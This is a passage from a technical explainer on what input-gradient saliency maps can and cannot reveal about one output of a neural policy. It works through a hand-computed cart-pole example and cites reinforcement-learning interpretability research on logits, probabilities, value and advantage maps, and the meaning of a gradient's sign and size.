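# What an input gradient can and cannot tell you about one output of a neural policy

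## Policies, outputs and input gradients

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses actions. It takes in an observation, such as sensor readings or the last few frames of a video game, and outputs an action or a probability for each available action. Engineers build these networks to play games, steer vehicles and move robot limbs. They mostly train them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase the reward it collects. Training produces thousands or millions of weights but no explanation of why a given observation leads to a given action.

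The input gradient takes the least computation of the ways to try to explain one output of a policy. It measures how fast one of the network's output numbers would change if each input changed slightly. With images, people usually colour each pixel by the size of its derivative to make a saliency map. These maps are quick to make, but it is easy to read too much into them. In a game of Pong, whether a bright patch over the ball supports the conclusion that the agent tracks the ball depends on exactly what the derivative measures.

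### What a policy puts out

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state of the world, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action, and the agent samples an action from that distribution. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) also distinguishes the state from the observation, which is the part of the state that the agent receives. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so game-playing networks usually receive a stack of recent frames as one observation.

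When the agent chooses from a short list of actions (Atari games have between 3 and 18), the last layer of the network typically gives each action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Two actions with logits 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. For a continuous action such as a motor force, the network can output the force itself, often through the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

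Many of these networks also output a value estimate, which is a forecast rather than an action. A state value is the total future reward the agent can expect from the current state if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. An action value, written Q, is the same forecast if the agent takes a particular action first. Some agents have no separate policy and take the action with the highest Q.

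Very simple units do most of the computation inside the network. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a sum s, then outputs max(0, s), which is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope with respect to s is 1 when the unit is on (s > 0) and 0 when it is off.

### A policy small enough to do by hand

Consider a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right, and it observes two numbers: θ, the angle of the pole in radians, positive when the pole leans right, and ω, the angular velocity in radians per second. It computes a score z and then a force u:

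z = 8θ + 2ω − 12·max(0, θ − 0.2)

u = tanh(z)

A positive u pushes the cart right, and 1 is full force. The weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, not learned in training. The first two terms are an obvious choice, since the cart must move right to get back under a pole that leans right or is falling right. The third term is a ReLU unit that stays at zero until the lean reaches 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, and then lowers the score by 12 for every further radian. The score's slope in θ therefore changes from 8 to −4 at that point, which is odd for a balancing policy, though a trained network could contain such a bend.

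### Partial derivatives and the backward pass

A partial derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the pole is leaning a little and not rotating. The ReLU unit is off, so the score is z = 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The score rises by 8 for each radian of lean and by 2 for each radian per second of rotation, so the gradient is ∇z = (8, 2).

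At z = 0.8, the force is u = tanh(0.8) = 0.664, and the slope of tanh is 1 − 0.664² = 0.559. By the chain rule, the force's gradient is this slope times the score's gradient, so ∇u = 0.559 × (8, 2) = (4.47, 1.12). The force and the score therefore have different gradients, even for the same network and observation.

One backward sweep gives the gradient for every input, even in a network with thousands of them, because the calculations for different inputs share nearly all their steps. After an ordinary forward run, the software starts with the number 1 at the chosen output and works back towards the inputs, multiplying by each weight and slope along the way and adding where routes meet. In the pole policy, the 1 at u becomes 0.559 at z. Multiplying that by the weight of 2 gives 1.12 at ω, and multiplying it by the weight of 8 gives 4.47 at θ by the direct route. The weight of −12 gives −6.71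 at the ReLU unit, where multiplying by the slope of 0 leaves nothing to pass back. If the unit had been on, the −6.71 would also have reached θ and made the total there negative.

In general, the derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path adds the product of the weights and slopes along it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Backpropagation computes this sum. Training uses the same method to compute derivatives with respect to the weights. Atari agents commonly receive four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. Nudging those one at a time would take 28,224 extra runs of the network, while backpropagation needs a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues note that methods that mask parts of an image and rerun the network can take hours for one image.

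### The first-order formula

The use of a gradient is to predict what a small change would do. Write x for the observation, d for a change to it and f for the output. Then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

where the dot means: multiply each input's derivative by that input's change, and add up the products. The smaller d is, the better the approximation, and the error shrinks faster than d does.

Suppose the pole leans 0.01 radians further and is swinging back at 0.02 radians per second, so d = (0.01, −0.02). The formula predicts a change in force of 4.47 × 0.01 − 1.12 × 0.02 = 0.0224. Recomputing tanh at the new input gives an actual change of 0.0218.

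That formula contains all the information a vanilla gradient provides. ("Vanilla" means the gradient as calculus gives it, without smoothing, altered backpropagation or multiplication by the input.) The formula covers one output, one observation and changes small enough for the approximation to hold. It has no term for what the policy does in other situations, how it came to behave this way, or whether the world could ever produce the change d. Drawing such conclusions from a gradient requires further premises, which need their own support.

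### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures the output's sensitivity to an input. People who look at a saliency map often want to know the input's contribution instead, which is how much of the output its current value accounts for. A contribution is defined only relative to a baseline, a reference value for the input.

When the pole leans at θ = 0.1 without rotating (ω = 0), the force has a sensitivity of 1.12 to angular velocity. Against a baseline of zero, however, the angular velocity contributes nothing, and the lean accounts for the whole force of 0.664. It would be a mistake to read 1.12 as the angular velocity's share of the force.

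Ancona and colleagues give an example in which two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow into a total capital of 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, so the sensitivities are 1.05 and 10. If somebody has put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, the first has contributed 10,500 and the second 1,000. The gradient correctly shows that the next coin should go into the second investment, but it doesn't show that most of the present capital came from the first.

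An input can also contribute a great deal to an output while its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 caused the entire increase in the output.

Units help distinguish a sensitivity from a contribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that a sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output. Its example is the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂), evaluated where both inputs are 0. The output there is 1, all of it from the cosine, but the derivatives are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, which would suggest that X₁ is the input that matters.

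Two popular methods turn gradients into contributions. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input's present value, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients averages each derivative along the straight line from a chosen baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by that input's change from the baseline. For the force in the pole example, gradient × input gives the lean a contribution of 0.1 × 4.47 = 0.447, well short of the actual force of 0.664, because tanh is steeper near zero than at the actual input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly 0.664. Its contributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. However, the contributions depend on the baseline. With a baseline lean of 0.05 radians, the lean's contribution to the same force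 is 0.284.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, checked this on data whose true formula they knew. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 cases of Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, then explained its outputs on 1,000 new ones. The plain gradient was close to 1 for X₁, X₂ and X₄ whatever their values were, since the formula has a slope of 1 in each. These gradients correctly measure sensitivity, but they don't show which input made a particular output large. X₂ averages 2 in these data, so gradient × input should attribute about 2 to it on average, while a method that uses the average as its baseline attributes much less. Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they measure different things, and less because some are good and others bad, which is consistent with the algebra at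 least for the plain gradient.

### Where the method came from

Bau (2024) suggests in *Salience Maps* that drawing the gradient as a heat map may be too simple an idea to credit to anyone. The usual reference is *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which cites a similar 2010 technique by Baehrens and colleagues. Simonyan and colleagues had a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and they wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph by their influence on one class score.

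They began with a linear score, where each pixel has a fixed weight, and treated the size of that weight as the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but the first-order formula approximates it near any given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. One backward pass computes all of them. For a colour image, the map shows the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel.

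The first step of that argument is about sensitivity rather than attribution. In a linear model, an input's weight is the output's sensitivity to it, whereas Koenen and Wright hold that an ideal attribution should be proportional to the weight times the input's value. Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels. They got a top-5 error of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation contest, while the winner, trained on object locations, got 29.9%. The maps therefore carry information about where the object is, but this result for photographs and classifiers leaves open how a map relates to an agent's decisions.

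Researchers soon applied input gradients to agents too. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) took the absolute value of the gradient of two output streams of a game-playing network with respect to frames from the driving game Enduro, and overlaid the result on the frames in red.

Other methods changed the gradient computation, mostly to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass so that a signal gets through a ReLU unit only if the unit is on and the signal is positive. Grad-CAM takes the gradient only back to an internal convolutional layer, averages it over each of that layer's feature maps, and adds up the maps with those averages as weights. This gives a coarse, blurry heat map.

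### Present use

The plain gradient is still used, sometimes in training rather than to explain a policy to people. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train agents on recorded video without rewards, then give them new tasks. At each training step, the method differentiates a value estimate with respect to the image, keeps the pixels with the largest gradients and blanks out the rest. The image encoder must then predict what happens next from both the masked image and the full one.

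On four tasks with a simulated walking robot, the average return was 439 when training used the masked pictures and 341 when their weight was set to zero. Removing the whole prediction stage gave 345, so practically all of the gain on this robot came from the masks. Giving them too much weight lowered the return to 396, and on another robot, the Cheetah, the stage made no difference. Gradients of a value estimate evidently pick out pixels that are useful for training, at least in some settings. Return scores can't show whether the value depends on those pixels.

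Researchers who want explanations often use methods other than the plain input gradient. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked how agents' reliance on objects such as the ball and the paddle changes during training. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation because its maps are typically sharper and more localised than gradient maps. This method redistributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. They also repeated their key results with the plain gradient and other methods.

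A sharp map is useful for adding up scores over a paddle a few pixels wide, but its sharpness is weak evidence that it is right. Ancona and colleagues proved that a standard form of relevance propagation is identical to gradient × input in a ReLU network. They also remark that nobody knows how much of the sharpness gained by multiplying by the input is just the sharpness of the original image.

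## Which output number is differentiated

Backpropagation starts from a single number, but a policy network computes many. An Atari agent with 18 actions might compute 18 logits, 18 probabilities and an estimate of future reward for each observation, which gives at least 37 possible gradients. These gradients can differ, even in the sign of an input's effect, so a saliency map is hard to interpret if its caption leaves out which output was differentiated.

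The usual candidates, for an action a, are these:

| Scalar | What its gradient gives |
|---|---|
| Logit, z_a | How fast the raw score of a rises, whatever happens to the other scores |
| Probability, π(a) | How fast a becomes more likely at the expense of the other actions |
| Log-probability, log π(a) | The same, as a proportion of the present probability |
| Action value, Q(a) | How fast the reward forecast rises if the agent takes a now |
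| State value, V | How fast the reward forecast rises if the agent simply follows its policy |
| Advantage, A(a) = Q(a) − V | How fast a improves compared with what the policy earns on average |
| Mean of a continuous action | How fast the command itself rises, such as a force or a steering angle |

The last row covers policies that control motors and steering, which often output the mean of a normal distribution and sample the actual command from that distribution. The pole policy's force u is not random, but it plays the same role as the mean.

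### The chosen action has no useful gradient

The table omits the most obvious candidate, the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the cart can only push right or left, always at full force. The policy gives "right" the logit z/2 and "left" the logit −z/2, with the score z from before, and takes the action with the higher logit (an operation called argmax). When the pole is not rotating, z is positive for every lean between 0 and 0.6 radians, so the policy chooses "right" throughout that range. A slightly larger lean within the range doesn't change the action, so the derivative of the action is zero. At 0 and 0.6 radians the action switches, so the derivative doesn't exist there.

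The gradient of any argmax is zero, apart from ties. To explain a discrete choice with a gradient, a researcher has to differentiate a number that the choice depends on and that varies smoothly with the input, and picking that number is part of the explanation.

### From logits to probabilities

Written as a formula, the softmax is

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Taking logarithms gives

log π(a) = z_a − log Σ_b exp(z_b)

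Now differentiate with respect to the inputs. By the chain rule, the last term yields each ∇z_b multiplied by exp(z_b) and divided by the sum of the exponentials, and that ratio is π(b). So

∇log π(a) = ∇z_a − Σ_b π(b)∇z_b

The gradient of an action's log-probability is the gradient of that action's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. The gradient of the probability itself is π(a) times this difference.

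At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the two logits are 0.4 and −0.4, and the probability of "right" is 0.690. The logits have gradients (4, 1) and (−4, −1), and their probability-weighted average is (1.52, 0.38). Subtracting that average from (4, 1) gives the gradient of the log-probability of "right", (2.48, 0.62). Multiplying this by 0.690 gives the gradient of the probability, (1.71, 0.43).

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula can also be written as Σ_b π(b)(∇z_a − ∇z_b), which contains only differences between logit gradients. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap for a probability is likewise a weighted sum of differences between the heatmaps for the logits. If the heatmap for one class also highlights an object of another class, the subtraction removes that object.

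With two actions there is only one difference to take. The probability of "right", its logarithm and the probability of "left" must therefore all agree on the ratio between the inputs, here 4 to 1 in favour of the lean. This agreement is easy to mistake for a general rule. Give the cart a third action, "don't push", with the logit 1 − 10θ, so that coasting becomes less attractive as the pole leans right. At the same observation the probabilities are 0.47 for right, 0.21 for left and 0.32 for coasting. The log-probability of "right" now has the gradient (6.12, 0.74), a ratio of about 8 to 1. For "left" it is (−1.88, −1.26), or about 1.5 to 1. How much more the lean matters than the rotation depends on which action somebody asks about. (A probability and its own logarithm still agree, since one gradient is a multiple of the other.)

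### A shift that leaves the policy alone

In the two-action example, adding −10θ to both logits leaves the policy unchanged, because the difference between them stays the same at every observation. At a lean of 0.1, the logits become −0.6 and −1.4, but their difference is still 0.8 and the probability of "right" is still 0.690. The derivative of the "right" logit with respect to θ, however, changes from +4 to −6. A push to the right still becomes more likely as the pole leans further right, because the "left" logit falls faster, with a derivative of −14. Somebody who looked only at the derivative of the "right" logit would wrongly conclude that leaning further right makes that push less likely.

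Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general argument. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g, which can be anything. The softmax cancels g, so the probabilities stay the same, and so does the usual training loss, which depends only on them. They conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own and that practitioners should avoid it.

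Nothing in training prevents a network from learning a term like −10θ, even if nobody adds one on purpose. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) makes this point about image classifiers, and finds that changing a picture's brightness shifts the logits of a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, deliberately introduced such a shift into an image classifier, so that its logit heatmaps highlighted an irrelevant corner while its predictions stayed the same. Training a policy through its action probabilities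 also leaves this shift unconstrained.

The gradient of a probability can still mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that a tiny, fast ripple can change a gradient a lot while hardly changing the output. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000·θ) to the pole policy's score z moves the score by at most 0.001 but changes its slope in θ by up to 10, enough to reverse the sign of the original slope of 8. Only measurement can show whether a given trained network contains such ripples.

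### Why the maps look sensible anyway

Although a logit's gradient can be anything, the maps of ordinary classifiers often outline the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because the logits contain an accidental model of what images look like. If we treat exp(z_a) as proportional to the probability of seeing this image together with the label a, the softmax is Bayes' rule, and the logit's gradient points towards images that are more typical of a according to this implicit model. If the model resembles the real distribution of images, the gradient will follow features that real members of the class have. On this account, a map can look right because of what the network has learned about images in general, which may have little to do with how it distinguishes between classes.

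To test the idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second had an extra training term that pulled the implicit model towards real images, the third had a term that pushed it away from them, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average colour and measured the remaining accuracy. The gradient maps from the second and fourth networks were best at identifying pixels that could be replaced with little loss of accuracy, and those from the third were worst.

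They also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to delete from the ordinary network's inputs. The maps from the second and fourth networks worked better than the ordinary network's own maps. This is the most informative result because a map computed on another network cannot depend on the weights of the network it is supposed to explain. Since those maps still worked better, much of what makes these maps useful must be information about the images.

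The proof shows that gradients can change while predictions stay fixed, but these experiments do not, because the retrained networks were different classifiers, with accuracies of 72.20%, 74.87% and 76.60% against 78.01% for the ordinary one. When Srinivas and Fleuret generated images by following each network's logit gradients, an independent classifier recognised 73% of those from the network trained to model images, but 80% of those from the network that only had a penalty on large gradients. They do not explain this result, or why ordinary training would align the implicit model with real images.

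*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) gives a later account, which concerns robust classifiers. If a network responds less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that keep it realistic, its gradient must point mostly along realistic changes, which look meaningful to people. Both accounts come from work on photographs. The shift argument applies to any softmax policy because it relies only on algebra, but the explanation of why the maps look good may not carry over.

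### Differences between logits

A difference between two logits, z_a − z_b, is safer to explain than either logit alone because any shift shared by both logits cancels. The difference also has no upper bound, whereas the gradients of π(a) and log π(a) shrink toward zero as π(a) approaches 1. In the pole example, the difference between "right" and "left" is z itself, and its gradient is (8, 2) both before and after the shift. Using a difference requires someone to choose the action to compare against, such as "left" or "coast" when explaining "right". For a policy with many actions, the second most probable action is a natural choice.

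Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested contrasts of this kind on image classifiers while repeating an earlier study. They changed photographs very slightly along different gradients in nine networks. Following the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit. Following the gradient of the difference between that logit and the strongest rival's raised the correct class's probability and the networks' accuracy, as did using a weighted contrast with all the rivals.

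Another test used photographs of birds for which the network gave the second most likely species a probability above 0.1. Each photograph was blurred except in the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marked as favouring this runner-up. Before blurring, the runner-up had 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 0.461 with heatmaps of the logit and to 0.759 with contrastive heatmaps. Contrastive heatmaps are therefore the better choice for finding what makes a network favour one option over another.

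Some evidence favours single logits over probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods give considerably different results for logits and probabilities, and that logits gave better localisation. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but accept that logits may work better near saturation, where the gradients of probabilities vanish. But locating an object is different from explaining a choice, and vanishing gradients are a reason to avoid probabilities rather than a reason to use single logits. The difference between two logits avoids the vanishing gradients and, unlike a single logit, compares one action with another.

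### Actions with several components

A continuous command is already a number that can be differentiated directly. But a robot arm needs several of these numbers at once, and each has its own gradient, so drawing one map for the whole action requires combining them first.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, do this for a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of robot actions at a time. They average the actions in a series into one vector u and take its dot product with its own direction, u/‖u‖, which they hold constant during differentiation. The result equals the length of u. Its gradient also equals the gradient of that length, because a small change at right angles to u doesn't change the length to first order.

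The map shows which pixels would make the robot's current movement larger or smaller if they changed. A pixel that would only turn the arm, without changing its speed, scores zero. Zhao and colleagues use the map to check their method for keeping more information about the target object in the network's late layers. With the method switched on, a larger share of the total gradient fell on the target object in all five of their test sets. They take this as a sign that the action depends more strongly on the object. The result supports that for the size of the movement, but not for its direction, which the scalar doesn't measure and which matters at least as much when a robot reaches for a cup.

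### Value estimates are about reward

Many agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument". Training uses it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, an engineer can delete the critic's output and the agent will act exactly as before. The gradient of a state value therefore shows which input changes would raise or lower the predicted reward, but it cannot show on its own that an input affects the choice of action.

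*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The right decision depends only on whether the current part is defective. The expected future reward also depends on how many parts are still to come, so a good value estimate must respond to the length of the queue, which has no bearing on the decision.

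Garcin and colleagues also measured this kind of specialisation in agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. When the actor and critic had separate networks instead of shared image-processing layers, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. The split is only partial, because the actor's features also carried 37% more information about state values. A policy may well respond to some of the same things as the value estimate.

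Even when the two share most of a network, their maps can differ. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, compared them in Starpilot, a Procgen shooting game, using agents with one image encoder and separate outputs for policy and value. They kept only pixels whose gradient exceeded a tenth of a near-maximum value. The value maps covered large parts of the scene at every resolution. In one of two network designs, the policy maps narrowed as the images got sharper: the share of pixels below the threshold rose from about 72% at 64 × 64 pixels to 82% at 112 × 112, and what remained was mostly the agent's own ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. In the other design the policy maps stayed diffuse. (The paper calls its policy scalar a logit, but the formula it gives is log π(a), which is safe from shared shifts.)

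Action values fall in between. Since Q(a) = V + A(a), the gradient of an action value is ∇V + ∇A(a), and ∇V is the same for every action. Like the shared shift in logits, V cancels when the agent compares actions, but it is informative rather than arbitrary because training ties it to actual rewards. ∇V can also be much larger than ∇A(a). In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 in a trained agent, while the best action beat the second best by only about 0.04. These figures compare values, not gradients, but with such proportions a gradient map of Q could easily be mostly a map of V. That does no harm to Sun and colleagues' method, whose training masks come from an action value and can use anything that bears on reward, but it is a serious drawback when explaining why an agent chose a particular move.

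*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect in chess by removing pieces instead of taking gradients. In one position, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so methods that track Q or V mark it as important. Puri and colleagues instead apply a softmax to the action values, which cancels any shift common to all moves. They also discount pieces whose removal mainly changes the relative values of the other moves.

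They then gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players, who solved 57% without any map, 72% with the new maps and only 25% with maps of the change in the chosen move's value. This suggests that a map of the wrong scalar can be worse than no map, at least for people trying to find a move.

### Value and advantage maps in Enduro

The network that Wang and colleagues built makes the comparison easy because it computes V and the advantages in two separate streams, then combines them into action values. Their maps show two moments in Enduro. In the first, the road ahead is empty, and the value map is bright on the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map is nearly blank. In the second, a car is directly in front, and the advantage map is bright around that car. Their explanation is that steering left or right hardly matters on an empty road but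 matters a great deal just before a collision.

The digits in the score display may help to predict reward, and a bright patch over them in the value map is consistent with that. But the patch does not show that the agent uses the score to choose its actions.

Two moments of play can illustrate a pattern but can't show that it is general. It also matters which advantage is differentiated. To combine the streams, the network subtracts the average advantage from each advantage and then adds V, so adding the same function of the input to every raw advantage would leave every action value unchanged. Wang and colleagues' formula differentiates the advantage stream's output for the best action. If that means the output before the subtraction, the map has the same weakness as a map of a single logit. Differentiating the advantage after the subtraction would remove that weakness.

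### Finding errors in one stream

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the value and advantage streams separately in agents that played Breakout and Seaquest. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and one agent never learned to do so. Its value stream still had stronger gradients on the oxygen bar than its advantage stream did. An emptying bar predicts the end of the game, and so less reward, whether or not the agent has learned to surface.

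Viewing the value and advantage streams separately proved most useful for debugging. While the researchers were developing another Seaquest agent, its network contained programming errors but still scored more than 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as well as a comparable network, so they had no reason to suspect a problem. In the separate views, only the advantage stream appeared to have learned anything, and the value stream's gradients were strong but chaotic. This led the researchers to two errors in the value stream: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake where the two streams merge.

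They used guided backpropagation because they found plain gradients too noisy for debugging. This method alters the signals as they pass back through the network, so "strong but chaotic" describes altered signals and the case is not direct evidence about plain gradients. The diagnosis itself is solid, because a programmer can check the code to confirm that a layer is wrongly connected. A map of the combined action values would have mixed the two streams and made the fault harder to locate.

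## What the sign and size of a gradient mean

Differentiating one output gives a number for each input. The number's sign gives the direction in which the output moves if the input rises slightly, and its size gives the rate. A positive sign does not necessarily mean that the input favours the action, and a large size does not necessarily mean that the input is important, though people often interpret them that way.

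### An input can favour an action and have a negative gradient

Suppose the pole leans right at θ = 0.3 and is not rotating. The ReLU unit is on, so the score is z = 8 × 0.3 − 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, which gives a push to the right of 0.834. An upright pole would give a score of 0 and no push, so the push is due entirely to the lean. But the derivative of the score with respect to θ is 8 − 12 = −4, so the policy would push slightly less hard if the pole leaned slightly further. At θ = 0.31, for example, the score is 1.16.

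Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help. Gradient × input gives 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2, which has the wrong sign, and its size is right only by a coincidence of these weights. This calculation uses a slope of −4 all the way from an upright pole, but the slope is 8 for the first 0.2 radians.

Whether the lean counts for or against the push also depends on which lean it is compared with. A lean of 0.25 gives a score of 1.4, so the present lean lowers the score by 0.2 compared with that one. The sign of the gradient gives the result of comparing the present lean with a slightly smaller one. To compare it with an upright pole, a method has to use what the network computes for an upright pole.

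### Recoding an input can flip the sign

An engineer could just as well count leans to the left as positive. With the weights adjusted to match, the cart would behave exactly as before, but at θ = 0.1 the derivative of the score with respect to the lean would be −8 instead of 8. The sign of a gradient therefore means nothing without the convention for the input. (Gradient × input survives this change, because the input's sign flips too: −0.1 × −8 is still 0.8.)

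In image data, larger numbers usually mean brighter pixels. Storing the same images as negatives would flip the gradient's sign at every pixel. Even under one convention, the sign depends on what surrounds an object. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduces a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, gives the example of a network that recognises balls. If the ball is dark on a bright background, brightening its pixels makes it harder to recognise, so the gradient there is negative. For a white ball on a dark background the gradient is positive, even though the ball is the evidence in both images.

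### What absolute values throw away

The ball example is a good reason to drop the sign when the aim is to find an object, and many tools do so. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, returns absolute gradients from its Saliency method unless the user sets abs=False. Simonyan and colleagues justify the absolute value by noting that it shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. This justification applies when it doesn't matter whether the score rises or falls.

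For a policy, the sign of the gradient usually matters a lot. If we flip the sign of every weight in the pole policy, it always pushes the cart away from the falling pole. Its gradient at θ = 0.1 is then (−8, −2) instead of (8, 2), so the absolute values are the same for a policy that balances the pole and one that knocks it over.

The first-order formula also fails without the signs of the gradient. At θ = 0.3 the gradient of the score is (−4, 2). If the lean and the angular velocity both rise by 0.01, the formula gives a change in the score of −0.04 + 0.02 = −0.02. With only the absolute values 4 and 2, a reader might expect a rise of 0.06. Absolute values also hide opposite signs at the same pixel in successive video frames, which can reflect a response to motion.

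Ancona and colleagues left absolute saliency maps out of their comparison of attribution methods because these cannot separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. They tested whether methods that keep the sign, such as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, give scores that predict changes in the output. For each of about a thousand examples, they set 100 random groups of inputs to zero, one group at a time, and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the group's scores. On simple networks the correlation was close to 1 for some group sizes, and removing inputs with negative scores could raise the output. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign. A method must therefore keep the sign to distinguish support from opposition, but on a large network that may not be enough.

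### Signs of averaged gradients

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that when gradients are averaged along the line from an input towards a baseline, the sign of the average can depend on how much of the line it covers. Computing such an average is the first step of Integrated Gradients.

For example, if we move the pole from θ = 0.3 back towards upright, the average slope of the score is −4 over the first third of the way, 0 over the first half and +4 over the whole way. The proof breaks the output into waves of different frequencies and considers a pixel with only one frequency. The average slope of a wave over a stretch depends on where in the wave's cycle the stretch ends, so the slope can be positive, negative or zero while the strength of the wave stays the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a positive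 or negative sign does not necessarily reflect a contribution of the same sign.

This result applies only to averaged gradients, not to the vanilla gradient, and the proof defines "contribution" as the strength of a wave rather than a difference from a baseline. The proof also uses an idealised pixel, so it shows that the sign can mislead but not how often. The sign has a clear meaning again in the full Integrated Gradients method, because that method is complete. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that completeness is what gives the sign and magnitude of an attribution their meaning.

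Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend squaring the gradients before averaging them, so that positive and negative values cannot cancel. They tested this by deleting pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of rank and recording the classifier's remaining score, where lower is better. Squaring lowered the score from 0.179 to 0.157 for SmoothGrad and from 0.182 to 0.168 for the average along the line. But deleting a pixel can brighten or darken it, so the sign of a gradient alone does not predict whether deletion will lower the score. Ranking by size therefore has an advantage in this test that it would not have in predicting which way a car will steer.

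### The size depends on the units

A derivative is a change in output per unit of input, so its size depends on the unit. At θ = 0.1 the score's gradient is (8, 2), so the lean looks four times as important as the rotation. If the sensor reports the lean in degrees instead, the first component becomes 8 × π/180 = 0.14 per degree, and the rotation looks 14 times as important as the lean, even though the policy has not changed.

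Converting both inputs to degrees would restore the original order, but wouldn't make that order right. An angle and an angular velocity have no common unit, and measuring time in minutes instead of seconds would change the ratio again. Pixels are easier to compare because they all measure brightness on one scale. The same problem arises when a policy receives a camera image together with a speed, a joint angle or a distance.

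A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the input's spread, such as its standard deviation over many observations. Suppose the lean typically varies by 0.05 radians and the angular velocity by 0.5 radians per second. The products are 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so a typical change in the angular velocity moves the score more than a typical change in the lean. These products are the same in any units because a change of units divides the derivative by the same factor that multiplies the spread.

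These products depend on which observations are used to measure the spread. A policy that responds strongly to the lean keeps the pole nearly upright, so the lean varies little and looks unimportant. The products give a fair description of what varies during normal operation, but they can understate the importance of an input that the policy controls well.

### Normalised observations

Reinforcement learning software often applies this scaling without anyone deciding on it for the sake of an explanation. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of training choices, describes the usual procedure and remarks that publications don't always mention it. The software keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each input and passes the network

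x̂ = (x − μ)/σ

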